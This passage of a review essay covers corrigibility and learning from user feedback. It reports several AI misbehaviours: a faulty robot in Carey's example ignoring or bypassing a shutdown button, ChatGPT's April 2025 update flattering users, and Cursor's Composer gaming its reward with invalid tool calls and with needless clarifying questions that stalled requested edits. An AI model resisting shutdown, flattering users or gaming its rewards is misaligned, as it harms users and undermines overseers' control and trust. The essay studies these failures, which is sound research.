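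The post includes an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, a co-author of the papers on assistance games and the off switch. Russell made several replies:

- The AI in the example is certain of something false because its designers gave every other possibility a probability of zero. A sensible design starts from weak assumptions, and the AI then acts cautiously, observes and asks permission.
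- Continuing to observe is itself an action. If it might do harm, for instance by using scarce resources, the AI should ask about that too. If it is guaranteed to be harmless, there is nothing to object to.
- A small error need not be a disaster. If maximising a slightly wrong goal still gives people 99.9% of the possible value, they are probably far better off than they would be on their own.
- Finding a rule for learning human values is real progress, just as writing down a correct square-root algorithm is progress towards finding the square root of a trillion-digit number.

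Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning values would be much simpler than the values themselves, but replied that an AI stops exploring when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He also thinks that any learning rule people currently know how to state would settle on values far from what they want. A perfect rule would produce an AI that nobody needs to switch off, but if the developers had left out a line of code, the AI would not let them add it.

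The post argues that the main question is whether the AI can end up with a wrong model of what people want that no further evidence would correct. Russell's replies are convincing if the truth is among the possibilities the AI considers and it understands roughly how people's behaviour depends on what they want. Then an AI that no longer defers to people usually has good reason for its confidence. An off switch matters most when these conditions fail, but in that case the theorems give no assurance that it will work.

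### When the robot's model is wrong

Carey (2017) gives a worked example of this failure in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. A robot chooses between a safe path worth 1 and a risky path worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. The risky path is therefore worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programming error has changed the minus sign to a plus, so the robot values the risky path at either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes that path whatever the person tells it about θ. The robot is uncertain about θ, as the theory requires, but it doesn't consider that the formula could be wrong.

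The loss of 50 occurs in 5% of cases and costs 2.5 on average. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the game has a negative expected value whatever the person does. Carey then adds a shutdown button, which the person can press when the robot reaches a certain point on the risky path, and tests several designs:

| Design | What the faulty robot does | Best expected result for the person |
|---|---|---|
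| Robot decides whether to obey a shutdown order | Ignores the order | Below 0 |
| Robot is hard-coded to obey | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| Hard-coded, but able to bypass the button | Bypasses it | Below 0 |
| Same, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a sound robot | 0 |
| Same, with a shutdown reward equal to what it would otherwise expect, when bypassing costs a little | Shuts down | Above 0 |
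| Same, when bypassing gains a little | Bypasses the button | Below 0 |

Hard-coding works as long as the robot can't bypass the button. Adding rewards for shutdown is fragile, because a trivial gain from bypassing the button can reverse the result. Carey argues more broadly that a safety measure should depend on as little as possible. Verifying one small shutdown module is easier than verifying every assumption in a robot's model of human values, and people most need a shutdown button when some of those assumptions are wrong.

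A robot that always obeys will also carry out mistaken orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that infers a person's preferences from the orders and then does what seems best. A self-driving car should give up control when its owner thinks it is going too fast in snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch it to manual by accident. Milli and colleagues prove that with a correct model, the best robot of the second kind never does worse on average than the obedient one, and that it does better if the person sometimes gives the wrong order. The more mistakes the person makes, the larger its eventual advantage can be, but it also learns more slowly because the orders are less informative.

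As with inverse reward design, the robot can go wrong if it lacks a feature that matters to the person. Suppose an assistant sees only the price and duration of three train journeys. Journey A takes three hours and costs £30, B takes four hours and costs £40, and C takes five hours and costs £50. A manager orders B because it is the only one with a wheelchair space. If the assistant scores each journey by a weighted sum of price and duration, no choice of weights makes B strictly the best. Depending on the weights, the assistant will either overrule the manager in favour of A or C, or score all three equally.

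In simulations, robots that lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than they needed to be but still learned to do as well as possible. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

They also found a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing features. If the model is adequate, the preferences a robot infers from a single order by maximum likelihood, a common method, should almost always lead it to do what was ordered. The robot can therefore obey the first ten orders and check how often the preferences inferred from each order alone would have led it to the ordered action. If they often would not have, it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this made robots with missing features more useful without making the others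 less useful in the long run. But the check detects only one kind of error, and Carey argues that a system protected against some errors remains incorrigible when others occur.

Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now their designers should err on the side of obedience. That seems right for online value learning too, because people's orders can reflect changes that the robot's model cannot represent. An obedient robot can respond to these changes without understanding them.

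### Making assistance games practical

Assistance games are hard to solve because the robot has to plan for everything it might learn later. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of these games that can be solved exactly with little computation. It also shows that ordinary goal inference can leave a person unable to correct a robot, even if the person never makes a mistake.

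In their example, a person and a robot have built a stack of two blocks, and each will add one more. The "side" shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the "mixed" shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person places a block first. Someone who wants the side shape has only one correct move, but someone who wants the mixed shape can start with either. If the robot initially gives the side shape a probability of b, and assumes that the person is choosing as if they were building alone, a block at the side raises that probability to

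2b / (1 + b)

With b = 0.2, the result is one third. The robot still rates the mixed shape as more likely, so it puts its own block on top and completes that shape. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side and again completes the mixed shape. Whenever b is below one third, a person who wants the side shape can't get it.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot assumes that the person chooses moves partly to inform it. A person who wants the mixed shape loses nothing by placing a block on top, so the robot treats a block at the side as a clear sign that the person wants the side shape. With this assumption, the person can get either shape, whatever the robot's initial estimate of their goal. The method requires a distinct signal for each goal that the person can give without any loss, and many real tasks won't have such signals.

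It also depends on the person using the signals. Suppose 20% of people want the side shape, and those who want the mixed shape haven't learned the signals, so they start with either move equally often. The ordinary robot always builds the mixed shape and is right 80% of the time. The new robot is right for everyone who wants the side shape but only half of the others, or 60% of people in total. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that their approach makes a robot more responsive to people even if its model of them is inaccurate. In this example, it helps the minority who want the side shape, which the ordinary robot never builds, but the others do worse until they learn the signals.

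*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that helps a person build a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft. The assistant cannot see the plan, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. Both players gain a point for each correct block and lose one for each incorrect block.

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might stop the person from building so that it could do the work itself. Their solution was to have one neural network predict the finished house and the person's next move, and a separate search procedure use these predictions to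 plan.

The assistant also needed a model of human builders to train with. Programs that maximised the score built much faster than people, and programs that only imitated people built too slowly. The best model combined imitation with planning. When building with this simulated person, the assistant placed about 26% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant that learned by imitating a human helper placed about 3% and reduced the person's actions to 241.

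Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than without help. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They were particularly impressed by how it learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

This is good evidence that an assistant can keep learning a complicated goal while it works. The study measured helpfulness and didn't test whether the assistant would resist shutdown. The goal also stayed the same throughout each session.

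Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way. The assistant would talk to a simulated user with a hidden task, and a separate model that knows the task would judge whether the conversation completed it. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions and less reason to deceive the user, since convincing the user that an unfinished task was done would not raise its score.

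The assistant's performance would still depend on how realistic the simulated users are. In the Minecraft experiments, the assistant updated its beliefs about the house as the person built, but its model of how people build came from 18 recorded sessions with five people and did not change after training. A language model trained with simulated users who never change their minds would have little reason to check whether a real user has.

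## ChatGPT and Cursor: two products trained on their users' reactions

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at the coding company Cursor point out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that simulating a computer is much easier than simulating its user. A company with many users can avoid having to simulate them by training its product on their reactions. OpenAI did this with ChatGPT in April 2025 and withdrew the resulting version within days. In March 2026, Cursor described how it uses users' reactions to update its coding agent, Composer, as often as every five hours.

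### The April 2025 update

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time, and 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. In the last stage of training, the model wrote answers to prompts, and OpenAI scored each answer using several reward signals. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its written rules for its models, and whether users like them. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves.

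The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. A user asks about a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and the primary signal has the rest, the totals are

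honest: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w

flattering: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w

The flattering answer scores higher than the honest one once w is above 0.375. Suppose three changes each add 0.15 to w, starting from zero. With any one or two of them, the honest answer still scores higher, so testing each change separately would not reveal the problem. With all three, w is 0.45, and the flattering answer scores 0.68 to the honest answer's 0.62. Training makes higher-scoring answers more likely, so even a small difference in score can change the model's behaviour in many conversations.

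The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests. It also did well in an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the favourable results and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

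The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

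The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the update had trained the model partly to earn good ratings. The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and a model that has learned to please people in the moment will tend to do well on those measures. The expert testers were useful because they judged the model by a different standard.

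### Why quick approval favours agreement

People usually rate an answer before they can find out whether it was good advice. Someone who asks whether to send an angry email to their boss can immediately give ChatGPT's encouragement a good rating, but is unlikely to go back and change it when the boss replies the next day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

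Long-term satisfaction may have a similar bias. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, describes research by Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues, published in *Science* in March 2026. They gave 11 models about 2,000 stories from an online forum whose readers had mostly judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made participants surer that they were right and less willing to apologise. In one exploratory measure, the share who apologised or admitted a mistake fell from 75% to 50%. Yet participants trusted the sycophantic AI more and were keener to use it again, so a company that counted returning users would also reward flattery.

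The way people used ChatGPT had also changed. OpenAI said one of the biggest lessons was that people had started to use it for deeply personal advice, which the company had not seen as much even a year earlier. This distribution shift made thumbs-up ratings less reliable, because a user can test a spreadsheet formula before rating it but can't test advice about whether to leave their husband. The ratings themselves would not have shown that they had become less reliable.

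### Sycophancy in later models

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) complicates the idea that models learn flattery from human ratings. In the three sets of human comparisons it examined, people preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one set, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The gap was often largest where the user was right and deserved agreement.

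One result differs greatly from the averages. When users made refuted claims about moral or personal matters, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers from competing models. It was −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which collects judgements from annotators in five countries to study diverse values. Chatbot Arena is the most similar of the three datasets to ChatGPT's ratings, so the averages are less reassuring about feedback from ordinary users than they seem.

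Sycophancy also seems to begin before training on preferences. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models on three benchmarks after each stage of training. The models' sycophancy scores before preference training were already at least 92% of their scores after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

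In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured how often models drop a stated answer when the user objects. Every model that had any training after pretraining (learning to predict large amounts of text) did this, but models that had only been pretrained largely did not. Yang and colleagues disagree about the pretrained models, which abandoned correct answers under pressure 59% to 78% of the time in their own test.

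None of this contradicts OpenAI's account. If its primary reward signal was restraining sycophancy, the model already had a sycophantic tendency, which the new signal may have released and strengthened rather than created. But Yang and colleagues studied preference training that did not use live ratings from a product's users, so their results provide little evidence about how strong such a signal can be.

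A reward signal can also reduce sycophancy. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the average sycophancy score on a fixed set of test conversations fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

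OpenAI continued to learn from users. GPT-5 included a router that chose which model should answer each question. OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals such as when users switched models, which answers they preferred, and measured correctness, which doesn't depend on whether the user is pleased.

Models in 2026 still differ widely in how often they agree with users when they shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 of them messages designed to elicit undeserved agreement. Without any information about the user, the models' rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate in all 14, by about 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference.

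The study used synthetic users, so the rates may differ in real conversations. But the result is a concern for online value learning, which depends on systems learning more about the people they serve, because a system can use that knowledge either to help someone or to work out what they would like to hear.

Sycophancy also varies by topic. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, quoted by the software developer and blogger Simon Willison, found sycophantic behaviour in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was generally lower on other topics. Users have no quick way to check an answer about relationships or spirituality.

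### A new Composer every five hours

Composer edits code, runs commands and reads files for a programmer, who can accept its work, change it or complain. Each cycle of what Cursor calls real-time reinforcement learning has five steps:

1. Users work with the current version, and Cursor's software records how they respond.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions and converts the responses into rewards.
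3. It calculates how to adjust the model's weights (the numbers that define a neural network) and applies the changes.
4. It runs the new version through automated tests, including its own benchmark, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, the new version goes out to users.

Cursor has not published Composer's full reward function, but it gave a simplified example for Tab, an earlier system that suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give an accepted suggestion a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

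0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when it has at least a 25% chance of being accepted. The version trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If that increase is relative and the requests were similar, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and saw far fewer unwanted ones.

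Both systems need data from the model that is currently in use. The training method estimates how the average reward J would change if the model's weights changed slightly:

∇J = average of [reward × ∇ log π(a|s)]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the model takes action a in situation s, and ∇ stands for the direction in which to adjust the weights. The average must be over actions the current model takes. Suppose the previous version of Tab offered one kind of suggestion half the time and the current one offers it a tenth of the time. Data from the previous version would contain five times too many examples of it, and the update would partly correct behaviour that the model has already changed. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of Tab and collect data for the next step.

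For Composer, Jackson and colleagues say that old data would make training harder and increase the risk of overoptimisation. Even fresh data is noisy, so each update needs a lot of it. Cursor's Federico Cassano and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the computing company Fireworks explain one reason in Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. In a simulation, a model can try the same task 16 or 128 times, and training can compare the attempts. A real user's request gives only one attempt, and if it goes badly, someone's work suffers. Composer therefore learns its main skills in simulation first. Cassano adds that the model has to be good before it starts training on users' reactions, because people won't use a bad model and so won't provide feedback.

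Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before responses fell by 10.3%. Cursor reported these figures itself and gave no starting rates. If 80% of edits had stayed before and the increase is relative, about 82% stayed afterwards. That gain is small for a single test but would be worthwhile if it recurred with many updates. The measures are also close to what Composer's training rewards, so they have the same weakness as OpenAI's A/B test. The weakness is less severe here because programmers often have reasons to remove code that doesn't work.

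### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer found at least two loopholes in its rewards. The first involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer never received a negative reward for one. It learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that success scores 1, failure scores −1 and a broken call scores 0 because it is discarded. On a task with a 20% chance of success, a genuine attempt scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, which is worse than a broken call. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. In the example, a broken call then scores −1, so the attempt scores better. Jackson and colleagues do not say how they noticed the problem.

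The second loophole was that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. This loophole was harder to see because Cursor does want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But because of a quirk in the reward function, asking too many questions never lowered the reward, and the share of interactions with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the share.

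Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing, which works well because a programmer who is typing hasn't asked for anything and loses nothing if Tab makes no suggestion when it can't guess the next edit. But someone who gives Composer a task has asked for work, and every needless question takes up their time. A rule that is sensible in one product can therefore become a loophole in another.

### What brought each failure to light

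Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk in real-time training but is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and will object. The researchers write that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward by definition means a better model, and each attempted hack reveals a problem to fix.

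The condition in that argument is the difficult part. In both of Composer's loopholes, the reward failed to capture what users wanted, and training made the unwanted behaviour more common. Staff noticed the needless questions because they were watching a separate number, the share of interactions with edits. OpenAI had no comparable number for flattery before it released the April update. It had only the testers' impressions, and it released the update despite them.

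ChatGPT's users also had less reason to object than Cursor's. A programmer who gets a question instead of an edit notices immediately that the work isn't done, but a person who is told their plan is brilliant may come away happy. The bug-report argument therefore works better for failures that annoy people than for those that please them.

Cursor has a clear speed advantage. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and a corrected version can be ready five hours later. OpenAI recognised the problem about three days after the release began, and took about two more days to finish restoring the old version. But fast feedback shortens the delay in fixing a problem only after someone knows what to look for, and Cursor has not published how long either loophole lasted.

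### Narrow preferences

A thumbs-up or a kept edit expresses a narrow preference rather than a person's values. A kept edit shows that a programmer was willing to leave a particular change in a particular project. It doesn't show whether they would rather have a simpler program or want to keep their own skills in practice, and it provides no information about the people whose data the program will handle. Likewise, OpenAI can't tell from a thumbs-up what kind of adviser the user would want on reflection.

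Narrow preferences can still be useful. Composer's domain is limited, the feedback is recent, and whether code works is often easy to check. OpenAI used one kind of rating for ChatGPT's answers on everything from spreadsheets to marriages, a narrow signal for a nearly unlimited domain. That fits Shah's view that narrow value learning is reliable only within its domain.

Users' reactions also shaped only part of Composer's goal. New reactions changed its policy every few hours, but they didn't change the rule that converted reactions into rewards. When that rule turned out to be wrong, engineers had to change it by hand.

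### Frequent updates and testing before release

After the April incident, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a release, even if the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to experts' impressions, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before its release. A year later, it collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before releasing GPT-5.5, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

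That kind of review doesn't fit into a five-hour cycle. Automated tests do, but they cover only what someone has thought to measure. When it released Composer 2.5, Cursor said that existing benchmarks did not capture communication style and effort well, though both matter to users. Flattery and needless questions are largely failures in these same areas.

Frequent updates can also hide a slow decline. Suppose each new version is 0.1% worse than the last on some quality, too little for a test to detect. At one version every five hours, there are 144 in a month, and 0.999¹⁴⁴ is about 0.87, so the quality falls by 13% even though every version passed the test. Comparing each version with a fixed earlier one, as well as with its predecessor, would reveal the decline, but only for qualities that someone measures.

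Releasing rarely also has a drawback, because a fault that users have reported stays in the product until the next version. Small updates also make problems easier to trace. If a problem appears after a single change, engineers know where to look, whereas OpenAI had to work out which of several combined changes had caused the flattery. A reasonable compromise would be to update quickly on qualities that can be checked promptly and independently, such as whether code runs, and to hold back changes in how a model advises people until someone has reviewed them. Neither company has said it divides its updates this way.

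Cassano expects Cursor to need longer cycles between versions as Composer takes on longer tasks, since users may return only every few hours. Jackson and colleagues expect this feedback to be less frequent but clearer, because people will be judging a finished result instead of a single edit. Longer cycles would leave more time for testing, but a bad version would also stay in use longer before anyone could judge its work.

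The EU's AI Act addresses both feedback loops and repeated updates, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in employment or education. A general chatbot or coding agent will often fall outside these rules. Article 15(4) requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after any substantial modification. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. A provider could presumably plan for regular updates, but could hardly document a loophole that nobody foresaw. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, an amendment has postponed the part of the Act that contains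 Article 15 to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products. Article 43 is in a different part, but the assessment it requires checks compliance with the postponed requirements, so it should have little effect before those dates.

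## A small model retrained every night on its user's reactions

Cursor's reported gains for Composer come from a single A/B test, which can't show the cumulative effect of months of updates every few hours. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied repeated updates with much smaller models. In 127 separate runs of up to a year, the models worked by day and trained each night on that day's work. These Qwen3 models have 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters. They are small enough to run on a phone or a laptop, so people's reactions would never have to leave the device.

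### A day's work and a night's training

Most of the runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop. The model received a request, such as men's loafers in size 6.5 under $60, and had 15 steps to search, browse and buy something. WebShop scores each purchase from 0 to 1 by how well it fits the request. After each of the day's 30 tasks, a simulated user reacted in words, and a judge decided whether the model should learn from the attempt. At night, the model trained to repeat the attempts the judge had accepted, along with recent lessons from earlier nights. This training changed only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the otherwise fixed model. An exam on 50 other tasks, scored from 0 to 100, measured the effect.

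Kongsilp compared several judges:

- The true outcome. This judge accepted every attempt that scored at least 0.5. No deployed product has such a judge, so these runs set an upper limit.
- The user's stated verdict. A fixed rule read this without error.
- The model itself. It reviewed its own attempt, either with or without the user's words.
- A separate reader of reactions. This second small model saw the request and the user's reaction, but never the attempt or its result. Its weights stayed frozen during the runs, so the working model could not change them.

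### What the model learned, and what collapse meant

When the true outcome was used to judge the model's attempts, its exam score rose from 13 to about 62 within a week and stayed there. One such run lasted a year and ended at 61. Nearly all of the improvement came from learning to finish a purchase, and the model chose products no better than before. Before training, it bought something in 19% of exam tasks and its purchases scored 67 on average, which gives 0.19 × 67 ≈ 13. After two weeks, it bought something in 99% of tasks, with an average score of 63, which gives 62.

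In the runs that Kongsilp calls collapsed, the model bought something in only 4% of tasks. "Collapse" here means that the model stopped buying.

Models that judged themselves improved quickly at first. On day 7 they averaged 55 without the user's words and 45 with them, but by day 14 they had fallen to 27 and 23. Kongsilp also ran five self-judging models with the user's words for a year. Their average peaked at 52 around day 6, was back where it started by day 14 and ended the year at 5, with three of the five at 0. Other adapter designs, including two that froze the older parts, did not stop the decline. Between 17% and 47% of the self-judging models' lessons were failures, which is a plausible cause of the decline. But among these models, the share of failures only weakly predicted the final score, so something else may have contributed.

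A few correct lessons could be enough to improve the model. Training on the stated verdict gave each of the five runs at most seven lessons in two weeks, all of them successes. Three of the runs reached 54 to 61, and the other two barely improved.

### Thanks for trying

The first version of the reader learned mainly from about 40,000 reactions in real conversations, each labeled for satisfaction. It worked fairly well when the simulated user reacted plainly, with one fixed kind of sentence for each outcome. Four of its five runs scored between 34 and 59 on day 14.

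Kongsilp then made the simulated user more realistic, so that it might complain, give up politely, answer vaguely or move on without a word. A second reader, trained on a larger model's labels, interpreted this user's reactions. Three of its five runs fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. In each, the model had failed one to three tasks, the user had left with warm thanks for trying, and the reader had classified the thanks as approval.

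This mistake could do harm even if the reader made it rarely, because early failures are so common. In a later test, the reader mistook 15.8% of give-ups and polite complaints for successes. An untrained model buys nothing in about 24 of 30 tasks, and the simulated user gives up after roughly half of those. At that error rate, about two of the 12 give-ups become lessons on the first night, when there are few real successes to outweigh them. Misread failures also counted for more in training than successes, because each step was a separate example and a failed attempt could run to 15 steps, while a successful purchase took three or four. When Kongsilp counted each attempt once and waited for five new lessons before training, two of five runs still collapsed.

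The third reader first checks whether the user has given a clear verdict on the result, and only then scores the reaction. It mistook only 1.0% of the same give-ups and complaints for success, but it recognised 59% of plain acceptances, compared with 70% for the second reader. On day 14, four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60, close to the 63 for runs that used the true outcome. The fifth had collapsed after the reader misread a single give-up on the first night.

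Kongsilp extended these runs to 60 days, and the scores of the four good ones fell from between 36 and 44 on day 30 to between 9 and 22 on day 60. The runs with the true outcome stayed at about 62. The declining runs' lessons were still clean, with at most 10% failures, but there were only about two a day, compared with 20 for the true outcome. This shortage seems the likely cause, although the runs with the first reader had even fewer lessons and most of them kept their gains for two weeks. Kongsilp suggests testing this by limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day.

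### Users who cannot see the result

WebShop's simulated user could always tell whether the purchase was right. In a second environment, τ²-bench, the model handled customer service for an airline and a retailer, and Google's Gemini played the customers. Success on a task depended on the final state of a database that the customers could not see.

The third reader correctly identified these customers as sincerely grateful, but the agent had often used the wrong payment method or broken a rule. As a result, 80% of the lessons the reader accepted came from failures. Over 30 days, the larger model's success rate across all exam tasks fell from 23% to 4%.

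Customers' reactions were especially misleading on the airline tasks. Before any training, customers clearly approved after 30% of the failures and only 6% of the successes. This is probably largely because some airline tasks require the agent to refuse a request, and a customer who receives a refund against the rules has good reason to thank the agent. ChatGPT's users had a similar problem when they rated advice they had not yet tried. Interpreting reactions more accurately can't solve this problem, because the reactions don't contain information about whether the response was right.

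### How much the runs can support

Across 97 two-week WebShop runs, Kongsilp found that runs with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to end with lower scores (rank correlation −0.81). Part of this correlation comes from the runs with the true outcome, which all had no failures and scored above 60. Without them, the correlation is −0.61. The correlation is also partly circular, since a model that has collapsed produces only failures to learn from.

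The first night gives cleaner evidence because all the models start at about the same level. Of the 20 runs with a reader, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and it never learned anything.

These results are good evidence that a few wrong lessons can ruin a narrow skill when there is little else to learn from. They are much weaker evidence of how quickly a large commercial model would decay. Such a model may judge its own work better, and its developers would have far more feedback for each update. All the users were simulated, and most conditions had only three to five runs. The third reader's success on WebShop is not an independent test, because its labelling guide included a reaction almost identical to one that the second reader had misread. On WebShop, the model also got a second try at rejected tasks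 under every judge except the true outcome. This added a different kind of training, which may explain some of the gap between the judges.

### Training on raw conversations

*CharacterFlywheel* describes production chat models whose developers trained classifiers to predict users' reactions. It describes how to use these signals effectively in reinforcement learning as an open research question. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) found a way to train language models on conversations without a judge.

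Their method uses a language model's ability to correct itself after a complaint. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and objects. The same model then reads the conversation again, this time with the objection in view, and the method compares the two probabilities it gives to each token of its original reply:

A = log(probability with the user's next message / probability without it)

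If a word's probability falls from 0.6 to 0.15, A is log 0.25, or about −1.4, and training makes the word less likely in future. If the next message is about something else, the probabilities hardly change and the model learns almost nothing.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 real conversations. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 improved on all five main tests. For example, its score for following instructions rose from 83.9 to 85.0, and its score on a broad test of knowledge rose from 62.5 to 63.3. The declines were small. A 4-billion-parameter model dropped from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard mathematics and coding questions. The 8-billion-parameter model dropped from 14.0 to 13.4 on the same questions when it was trained on a random sample of conversations instead of a set chosen for containing feedback.

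Design differences help explain why these models improved while Kongsilp's decayed. Kongsilp's models copied whole attempts, so one misread reaction taught them to reproduce an entire failed attempt. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method can lower the probability of what the model wrote as well as raise it. When they instead trained the 4-billion-parameter model to copy the replies in the conversations, its win rate on open-ended questions fell from 37.9% to 18.9%. Their main experiment also used a fixed set of old conversations in which other models had written the replies, so a bad update could not worsen the conversations used in the next round of training, whereas it could in Kongsilp's nightly cycle.

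In their longest continuous experiment, a model learned three compatible preferences from 1,500 interactions with a simulated user and kept the earlier ones as it learned the later ones. At 30 tasks a day, that would be 50 days, by which time Kongsilp's third reader was well into its decline, so length alone does not explain the difference. But these preferences concerned the replies themselves, which the user could judge immediately. A user who thanked the model for a failure they couldn't see would probably mislead this method too.

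A follow-up study, *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026), reported weaker results for the method. On MemoryBench, a benchmark for learning from simulated feedback, it raised one model's average score from 49.2 to 49.6 and lowered another's from 49.8 to 48.7. The study's own method first splits each message into parts. A correction that the original task required changes the model's default behaviour. An optional refinement, such as a request for an analogy, trains a second adapter that determines when something similar would help. The method ignores everything else. With it, the two models scored 55.9 and 53.2.

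Li and colleagues also compared simulated and real feedback. An AI annotator found feedback that was relevant, specific and clear enough to act on in 97.0% of the simulated tasks but only 50.4% of the real ones. Results with simulated users may therefore make learning from reactions look easier than it is.

### Losing earlier safety training

In Kongsilp's customer-service runs, the larger model's overall success rate fell from 23% to 13%, even when the true outcome was used to judge success. About three quarters of its lessons came from airline tasks, where it succeeded most often. Its airline score rose from 28% to 35%, but its score on telecom tasks, which it never practised, fell from 32% to 10%, although every lesson was correct. Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when new training overwrites what a model learned earlier.

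A model can lose its safety training in the same way. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained two open models on three harmless tasks in turn: writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. In all six possible orders, both models ended up more willing to help with harmful requests. The share that Llama-3-8B complied with rose from 5.8% to an average of 33.5%. The order mattered a lot, since training on the science questions left Llama's rate at 10.4% when they came first but at 47.7% on average when they came last.

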